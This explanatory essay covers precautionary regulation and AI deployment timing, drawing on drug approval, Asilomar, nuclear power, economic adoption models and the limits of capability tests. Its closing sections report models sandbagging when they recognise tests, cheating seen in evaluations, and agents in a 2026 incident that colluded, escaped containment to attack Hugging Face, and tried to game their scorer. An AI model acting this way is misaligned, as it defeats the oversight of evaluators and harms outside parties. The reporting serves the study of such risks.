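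The economist Sam Peltzman published the first major attack on that law in 1973. About 40 new drugs a year had reached the American market in the decade before it, and about 16 a year did afterwards. He found little sign that the later drugs were any better, and estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines. In the same year the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new drugs reached patients in Britain well before patients in the United States. He called this gap the "drug lag".

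Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the law did not apply. They found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. By those figures, the law roughly doubled the cost of finding a drug, and something else accounted for the rest of the increase. The older drugs had not all been good, either. The FDA reviewed medicines approved before 1962 and, by 1984, had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

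A later change in the law gives cleaner evidence. From 1992 the FDA could charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and it began to decide much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved in that period and companies later withdrew as unsafe. The earlier delay had therefore lost more years of life than it saved. But much of that delay had come from a shortage of staff, so the gain supports faster review more than weaker standards.

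How strict the standard itself should be is the subject of a calculation by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, published in 2019 under the title *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* A conventional trial leaves a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Tightening that figure keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones. They looked for the figure that minimises the total expected harm to patients:

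expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance it passes anyway × harm of approving it) + (chance it works × chance it fails the trial × harm of rejecting it)

The harm of rejecting a good drug depends on how much death and disability the disease causes, a figure taken from national health statistics. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this estimate, the usual standard is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and nearly twice too lenient for prostate cancer.

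The exact numbers depend on how one weighs side effects against deaths, and a looser standard would probably lead companies to submit weaker drugs, which would increase the first term of the sum. The main result does not depend on these details. A regulator applying a single rule can be too cautious and too permissive at once, so there is no good answer to whether the FDA as a whole acts too late or too soon.

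### A halt before any harm

The clearest case of a limit that came before any known harm is the DNA researchers' moratorium on some of their own experiments. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but scientists generally complied.

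In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, using sealed facilities for the riskiest experiments and weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants, which made them binding on most American university researchers.

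The NIH began relaxing the rules within three years. In that time, researchers tested some of the fears directly and found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt from the rules.

The rules did hinder some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. But a rival group made human insulin in bacteria that same year, using synthetic DNA that the rules did not cover, and the FDA approved the product in 1982. The halt itself lasted about seven months. Any delay to medical progress was probably between a few months and a few years, and affected only some projects.

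This case arguably meets Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm, yet it is not among their 88 cases, perhaps because so few people resented it. The limit was also easy to undo, because the people under it had proposed it themselves, a single agency could loosen it, and experiments could show fairly quickly whether the danger was real. With the limits on irradiated food, testing did not settle the matter as quickly in practice. Shoppers remained reluctant to buy the food even after the World Health Organization declared it safe in 1981.

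### Nuclear power, read two ways

Critics of precaution often cite the fear of nuclear power as the most harmful false alarm. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American regulators tightened their rules and utilities stopped ordering reactors. The policy scholar John Graham argues that the country became deeply dependent on fossil fuels as a result. Coal smoke kills people every year, even without an accident. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971 by replacing dirtier fuels, which implies that building more reactors would have prevented more.

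Hansen and Tickner read the same history differently, blaming economics more than fear for stopping nuclear power. By September 1974, more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had forecast. Hansen and Tickner also cite the unsolved problem of radioactive waste and the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and point out that the United States never formally banned new reactors.

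The two explanations overlap more than either side admits, since changing safety rules during construction makes reactors more expensive. France faced the same inflation and oil shocks and still built more than fifty reactors. Germany is a better test of over-caution because after Fukushima it closed reactors that already existed, so construction costs were not a factor. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal replaced much of the lost power, and estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. That is strong evidence that Germany restricted nuclear power too much, but whether the United States did remains an open question.

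### How far these cases fit AI

Two features of the late cases apply well to AI. The first is entrenchment. Builders kept installing asbestos long after the evidence showed it was harmful, because their designs and suppliers depended on it, and removing it safely will now cost billions. Businesses that reorganise their work around an AI model will be similarly reluctant to give it up. Entrenchment can be undone in stages, though. The EU capped lead in petrol in 1981, and Germany taxed leaded fuel more heavily from 1985. As Andersen and Clubb note in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, hardly anyone protested when the EU banned leaded petrol in 2000.

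The second is that the industry holds much of the evidence. When the physician Irving Selikoff wanted to study asbestos workers in the 1960s, the manufacturer refused to share its records, so he had to use a trade union's instead. AI developers likewise test their models before release and decide how much of the results to share with outsiders. The parallel weakens once a model is on sale, because independent researchers can then test it.

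AI differs from earlier hazards most in its speed. Asbestos took decades to cause disease, while a new AI model can reach millions of users within days and be replaced by a stronger one within months. This creates a different and worse latency problem. Asbestos manufacturers could at least claim that dust levels had fallen since the exposures that made people ill. Exposure to AI keeps growing, so a clean record for last year's model offers limited reassurance about this year's.

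The small number of frontier developers should make limits easier to enforce. British inspectors could never have visited every building site where someone sawed an asbestos board. CFCs are a closer match, since DuPont alone had a quarter of the world market, and governments could control them at the factory. A rule for frontier models could work the same way, except for open-weight models. Asilomar is a weaker precedent than it looks, because governments enforced its rules through research grants, and private companies build most frontier models with their own money.

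The hardest difference to deal with is that AI is general-purpose. Regulators could ban CFCs in spray cans and leave refrigerators alone, and the FDA judges a drug for a particular disease. It eventually approved thalidomide, in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it from pregnant women. A frontier model has no single use by which to judge it. The calculation by Isakov and colleagues would support a lenient standard where a model helps people who have few alternatives and a strict one where it adds little, but a regulator deciding whether to allow its release has to choose one standard for both.

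## What do formal models say about when to start?

The drug-approval calculation by Isakov and colleagues takes the time of the decision as fixed, with the regulator saying yes or no once a trial has ended. A government deciding about AI can also wait, and economists have a way to work out what waiting is worth. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Land left alone this year can still be built on next year, but building on it destroys the wilderness permanently. If people expect to know more next year about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits misses. This is a form of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Claude Henry reached much the same result that year in *Investment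 Decisions Under Uncertainty*, and showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible course too often.

### A worked example

Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case releasing it does damage equal to 150. Nobody can withdraw the system once it is released. The government can allow the release now or delay it by one period.

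Release now: 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) = 20 − 15 = 5

Wait one period and learn the truth: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit, but the government then releases the system only if it is safe. So waiting is better, even though releasing now would do more good than harm on average. A government that only compared expected benefits with expected harms would have approved the system.

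Now suppose that nobody learns anything during the wait. With one period left, a release would bring 10 in benefits against 15 in expected harm, so the government would never allow it and would end up with 0. Releasing now would be better, because it yields 5. Delay is valuable only for what people learn or do during it.

Finally, suppose the government can withdraw the system after one period, that a period of use shows whether it is harmful, and that a harmful system does damage of only 15 in that time:

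Release now, withdraw if harmful: 10 − (0.1 × 15) + (0.9 × 10) = 10 − 1.5 + 9 = 17.5

That is almost twice the value of waiting. The best policy changed each time, even though the chance of harm stayed at 10%. Much of the disagreement among economists who model AI is about which of these cases AI resembles.

### Learning by waiting or by use

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman make the main case for going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. The number of sectors using the technology does not affect when a disaster would happen,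 so each year without one gives society mild evidence of safety, whether or not it uses the technology.

In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to go back. By Bayes' rule:

chance of disaster after t quiet years = 0.2e^(−t/20) ÷ (0.2e^(−t/20) + 0.8)

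The chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. The sectors with the least to lose adopt first, and others follow as the chance shrinks. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. The formula implies that no sector should adopt for roughly the first 18 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here for two reasons. A technology that improves faster is more capable, and so more destructive in a disaster. And when growth is nearly as fast as the rate at which people discount the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so a short delay loses little of it. This result holds only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage is small, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption.

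Unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler rule bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the rest free. In the model, some version of this rule is always better than no regulation. The limit applies from the start and is loosened if nothing goes wrong. In most political argument about AI, governments instead wait for evidence of harm before they restrict anything.

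The forty-to-sixty-year figure is illustrative and depends heavily on the assumption that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaces that assumption and gets nearly the opposite answer. In this model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so no harms can be discovered if nobody uses it.

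If AI can be withdrawn, the government should then sometimes allow full adoption even when it expects the first period to do more harm than good. Take a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 50 per period, and ignore discounting. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm, p, is below 20%. If a period of full use reveals the truth, adoption is worth:

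10 − 50p + (1 − p) × 10 = 20 − 60p

This is positive for any chance of harm below one in three. When the chance is between one in five and one in three, the first period is an experiment that does damage on average, but the information gained from it is enough to justify running it.

If AI cannot be withdrawn, the advice depends on whether the government would have adopted it without any prospect of learning. An optimistic government would have, and a pessimistic one would not. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of early adoption for each.

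| How people learn of harms | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory, over time | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Gans argues that testing before release works well for drugs and buildings but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Generative AI makes students' work harder to assess, which might discourage them, but over the years it might also give them personal tuition. A short trial could detect the discouragement but miss the benefit of the tuition. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of the argument, lists AI replacing workers as another harm that is hard to assess without real use.

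The weak point in Gans's model is its assumption that one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful. Asbestos would have seemed safe after such a period, because its diseases took decades to appear. When harm is that slow to appear, wide use adds to the eventual damage while the government learns almost nothing, and withdrawing the product comes too late to help. Learning through use is therefore a good argument for early release where harms show quickly, as with wrong answers or faulty code, but a poor one where they build up slowly.

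A government can also let a small group use the product first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this kind of trial in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In the worked example above, suppose that the government releases the irreversible system to a tenth of users, that benefits and harms shrink in proportion, and that the trial reveals the truth. This policy is worth about 8.6, compared with 5 for releasing the system to everyone and 9 for waiting, if waiting reveals the truth at no risk.

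A small trial may reveal nothing, however. In the model, the chance of learning something is:

(number of users ÷ number needed for certainty)^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that small trials reveal more. If it takes a million users to be certain, a trial with 10,000 has a 10% chance of success when α is 0.5 and a 63% chance when α is 0.1. The exponent is probably low for faults that any user might trigger and high for problems like political polarisation, which may not show until much of the population uses the product.

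Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society, and that a regulator cannot observe what developers believe. A tax on expected harm then fails because the regulator does not know how a given developer will respond. A two-stage decision works in their model. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, and after a trial it approves the product or has it withdrawn. Financial regulators have used such trials since 2015, and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was a voluntary version.

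### A speed limit that can be revised

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. People learn as a company scales a technology up and as time passes at a given scale. Some side effects appear only after both wide use and a long wait, which fits asbestos better than either of the simpler assumptions. In the model, the technology is irreversible, meaning its scale can never fall.

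In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company controls the technology and knows at least as much about it as the regulator does. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains more if things go well or suffers less if they go badly. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or how willing it is to take risks, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result across all those possibilities.

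The rule they find is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps how far the company may scale up, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might let an AI system reach 10% of its potential users in the first year, then raise the cap to 30% if the year was reassuring or keep it at 10% if the year was worrying. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would scale up if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.

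The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, because the company may turn out to know nothing extra. It then shows that the speed limit never does worse than that on average. A company that goes up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. A company that stops short must have a reason, such as private evidence of danger or the hope of learning more before committing. Because the company minds losses less than society does, any reason that makes it hold back is enough for society to want it to. The regulator can therefore let the company go slower without finding out why.

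Several other rules give the same guarantee, but this is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon. If a government bans a technology for ten years and learns after two that the technology is safe, it will want to lift the ban, and companies that foresee this may ignore the ban when they plan. A cap that is meant to change with the evidence avoids this problem.

However, the guarantee depends on the regulator's knowledge. A regulator who understands little about AI will put the cap in the wrong place, and the proof does not correct for that. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out races between rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where a limit on AI should stand today, and they think the world may still be some way from needing one. They judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems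 have since caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That is a fair description of what happened, but as with the swine flu vaccinations, the outcome does not settle whether the call was reasonable at the time.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

In the models so far, waiting reveals how dangerous AI is but does not make it safer. Waiting can also make AI safer by allowing time for safety research and new laws, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when it does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how much safety a delay adds. Its scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed several ways of pacing frontier AI.

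The danger in this scenario is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe in any month to at most about 1.6% for each of three leading companies. It also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than twelve months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. A lower risk limit tends to require more delay, but the second promise caps the delay. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides.

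The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30. Without any safety research, merely operating the final model would carry a monthly risk about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that risk 5.8 times. If the companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take just under three months, or about 17.2 months altogether:

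17.2 months needed ÷ 30 months available ≈ 0.57

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

Even 57% is too low in practice, because it leaves no computing power for building the new models. Gan therefore works out a policy that allows for both safety research and development. For the first twelve months, the companies put all their computing power into safety research and leave their models as they are. Their computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then repeat the original 18-month development programme with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

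Under the policy, customers get no AI services for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the services' value over five years. The loss is this small only because services grow so fast in the model that most of their value comes later. The model also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules, but real companies with nothing to sell for two and a half years would struggle to pay for new chips. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a gentler version that starts with seven and a half months of safety work is enough, and customers lose 4.1%.

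All these figures rest on assumed inputs. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the one-year lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgment that a twelve-month pause would lower the risk to 40%. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower risks, with medians of 5% to 10%. Starting from a lower risk does not change the 57% and 69%, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. They do change if some of what researchers learn from today's models no longer applies to the strongest ones. If half of it no longer applies, the policy requires safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

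Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so it could be below 57%. For now, a regulator could honestly promise a ceiling or a deadline like these, but not both.

Gan's model also bears on when a pause should start. In it, some of the risk comes from operating a powerful AI model and grows with every month of use. The rest comes from each step up to a stronger AI model, and going slowly does not reduce it. A pause in which safety research achieves nothing therefore raises the total risk, because it adds months of exposure without making the later steps safer.

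If research is equally productive throughout, a twelve-month pause devoted to safety works best at the very beginning, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. In a version where productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best start is in the tenth month, which brings the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the beginning. Starting too late raises the risk far more than starting too early, because three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of full-speed development. By month 17, even a pause spent on safety research adds more risk than it removes.

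### Delay measured in lives

Gan measures the harm of delay in lost services, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures it in deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure disease and reverse ageing. On this view, developing it is like having a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

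The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch that carries a probability x of killing everybody then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

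A more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety improves. Bostrom's formula for the best delay balances the falling risk of disaster against the deaths that occur in the meantime. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it removes 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, and at 50% it is two and a half years. At 90% the best delay falls back to about fifteen months, because most of the risk is soon gone. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace.

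The formula probably makes these delays too short. It uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which gives the right average lifespan. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. Putting that rate into the formula turns the delay of eight months into about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because people alive today will die at a rising rate as they age, but the gap shows how much one simplification can change the recommended delay.

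Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, especially in the first weeks or months. The best plan in these models is often to move fast until such a system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before full use ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In Gan's main scenario, it is better to pause at the beginning, mainly because Gan assumes that research on early models is as productive as research on later ones and protects against later models equally well. Evidence on how well safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next would therefore help in deciding when to pause.

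Bostrom does not present these results as policy advice, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might also move to less scrupulous companies or countries.

Bostrom states that the analysis counts only the interests of people alive now. It therefore includes the years of life that existing people would lose to human extinction, but not the loss of all later generations. Bostrom's earlier work shows why this choice matters. If future people count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of extinction.

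The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that stating the restriction does not excuse it, because readers may take the conclusions as advice and Bostrom can then reply that they follow from only one moral view. He also thinks the analysis misdescribes what living people want, since many care about future generations. He guesses that few would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

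The objection about consent is the most serious because it undermines the comparison with surgery. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom allows for people's dislike of risking their lives, which lengthens the best delay somewhat, but that is still a planner's estimate of what they would choose. He also finds that people would prefer different launch dates. The old and the ill gain from an early launch because they may not survive a long wait, while the young and healthy have more time to wait for better odds. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so a global vote might well favour a later date than a 75-year-old with heart disease would choose.

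### Where the advice changes

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how reversible AI is, where knowledge of its harms comes from, how large the harm would be, and whose lives count. The opening example, in which irreversible release was worth 5 and waiting was worth 9, can show how far each assumption would have to move to change the answer.

| Quantity | Value in the example | What would change the decision |
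|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | A harmful release costs 150 and cannot be undone | Release now if the government can withdraw the system before the harm reaches 100 |
| Source of learning | Waiting always reveals a harmful system | Release now if tests done while waiting catch fewer than about 71% of harmful systems |
| Size of harm | 150 | Release now if the harm is below 110 |
| Whose lives count | Everybody's | Release now if 50 of the 150 falls on people not yet born and the government ignores them |

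Better evidence would improve estimates of the size of the harm and the quality of the tests. A government could make release more reversible by forbidding companies to release open-weight models, even before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. That would move AI closer to the case in which early release is safest. No test or trial can show how much weight to give people who have not been born, and in the example, changing that weight alone is enough to reverse the decision.

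## Why do early warning signs leave room for doubt?

Real tests seldom settle whether an AI system is harmful, as waiting or running a trial does in most of the decision models above. They change the probability that it is harmful, and two people who agree on the new probability can still disagree about what to do.

Suppose experts put the chance that a new model could help somebody cause a disaster at 5%. They have a test that gives a warning for 90% of models with the dangerous ability, but also for 20% of models without it. The new model sets off the warning. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is dangerous is now:

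(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 ÷ 0.235 ≈ 19%

The figure is low because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous, and 45 of those would set off the warning. So would 190 of the 950 harmless models.

Whether 19% justifies a limit depends on how bad each kind of error is. Call the loss from a false alarm C, the loss from a missed warning M, and the chance of danger p. A limit does needless damage if the model is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × M. The limit is the better choice when:

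p > C ÷ (C + M)

Two officials can read the same test result correctly and still disagree about whether to restrict a model, because they weigh the possible mistakes differently. An official who thinks a missed warning is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on any chance of danger above 10%, while one who thinks it is three times as bad should act only above 25%. If the test suggests a chance between those two figures, the first official restricts the model and the second lets it through.

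They may also start from different estimates. The table applies the same test to three of them.

| Chance of danger before the test | Chance after a warning | Restrict if M is 9 times C? | Restrict if M is 3 times C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | No | No |
| 5% | 19% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 53% | Yes | Yes |

A better test would lead the two officials to agree. If both start at 5%, both would act once the test gives false warnings for fewer than about 14% of harmless models. A warning from a second test would raise the 19% to 52%, but only if the two tests make mistakes independently. Two sets of written questions about viruses would probably give wrong results for the same models.

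The 90% and the 20% in this calculation would themselves be guesses. Doctors can measure how often a cancer test is wrong by trying it on patients whose condition they already know, but nobody has a similar set of AI models known to be capable of causing disasters.

### What an easy test can show

Many tests for dangerous abilities are written questions, and most capable models can now answer them. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before it takes such a test, and that 99% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 80% of harmless ones. Passing raises the chance of danger only to about 6%, while failing lowers it to about 0.3%. An easy test is therefore useful as long as some models fail it. Once they all pass, the test no longer provides reassurance, and passing was never strong evidence of danger.

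Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that frontier models outscore experts on several tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But a written test cannot show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. Finding that out takes an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous or related task with and without AI help.

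Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial to date, in a laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

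Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI doing anything from cutting beginners' chances of success by about three quarters to multiplying them by more than two and a half.

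The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Suppose an official had thought it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it makes no difference. A trial this small misses a real doubling 64% of the time, and correctly finds nothing about 95% of the time when there is nothing to find. The null result should therefore lower the official's estimate from 50% to:

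0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer can fairly cite the main result as reassuring, even though a biosecurity official can fairly cite the 21 steps as a reason for concern.

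The trial is also old by the standards of AI. Most participants' sessions used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the results came out six months after the last session. At METR's rate, the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about four times since the trial ended. Models may not have improved as quickly in biology, but nobody can assume that they haven't improved.

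The trial also doesn't show what a more practised person could have done with the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed it a photograph of their work. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. If a model passes every written test and the only trial is an inconclusive one of its predecessors, a regulator is in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity".

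### Models that recognise a test

The calculation so far assumes that a model doesn't react to being tested. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and a model that can do this might behave differently in the test. It could do badly on purpose if it had learnt that showing a dangerous ability leads its developer to restrict or retrain it.

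Suppose a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and hides its ability when that happens. The test then catches 45% of dangerous models instead of 90%. After a warning, the chance of danger is 11% instead of 19%. The change matters more when there is no warning, because that result leads to a release. A clean result now lowers the chance of danger from 5% to only 3.5%, instead of to 0.7%.

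In 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR checked whether the model was strategically underperforming. It had an AI system review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out while working. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also turned up many cases of the model cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and the answers raised its confidence.

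That is reasonable evidence for one model, but it depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting what drives its answers, and on the developer answering the checklist fully. METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR's best-known measurement, a model's time horizon, has a different problem. It is the length of task that the model can complete. To estimate this, researchers need some tasks that the model fails. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November 2026 update that AI abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure".

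Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, saw the effect on her own forecasts. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and she guessed that the best would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, decided that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 hours to 66. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart:

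66 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 12.5, or about 3.6 doublings; 3.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 13 months

If a government had set a threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether this model had crossed it. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Most of the tasks it originally used for measurement took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For the longest tasks, researchers had often estimated the human time instead of measuring it. METR has since added harder tasks, and by November public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on them. That is close to Cotra's original guess, although horizons on different sets of tasks are not strictly comparable.

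Testing models on more tasks will not remove all the doubt. METR uses successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes people. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts as well raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. People also differ widely in speed, and if METR's testers were systematically fast or slow by a typical amount, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would shift the date a model crossed a given threshold by more than four months in either direction. These uncertainties affect the trend much less than the individual figures, but that is a problem for regulators because a threshold applies to individual models.

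Some abilities are hard to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises METR's results on tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results offer some reassurance to anyone who fears that AI will soon direct its own development. But developers train models most effectively on problems where a computer can check the answer, and those problems are also the easiest to turn into tests. Scores on such tests may overstate what models can do elsewhere, and progress in judgment, if it came, would be harder to detect.

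### The break-in at Hugging Face

An actual incident might seem to offer firmer evidence than tests do. The most serious so far came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them contained. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

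OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had been in contact with one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

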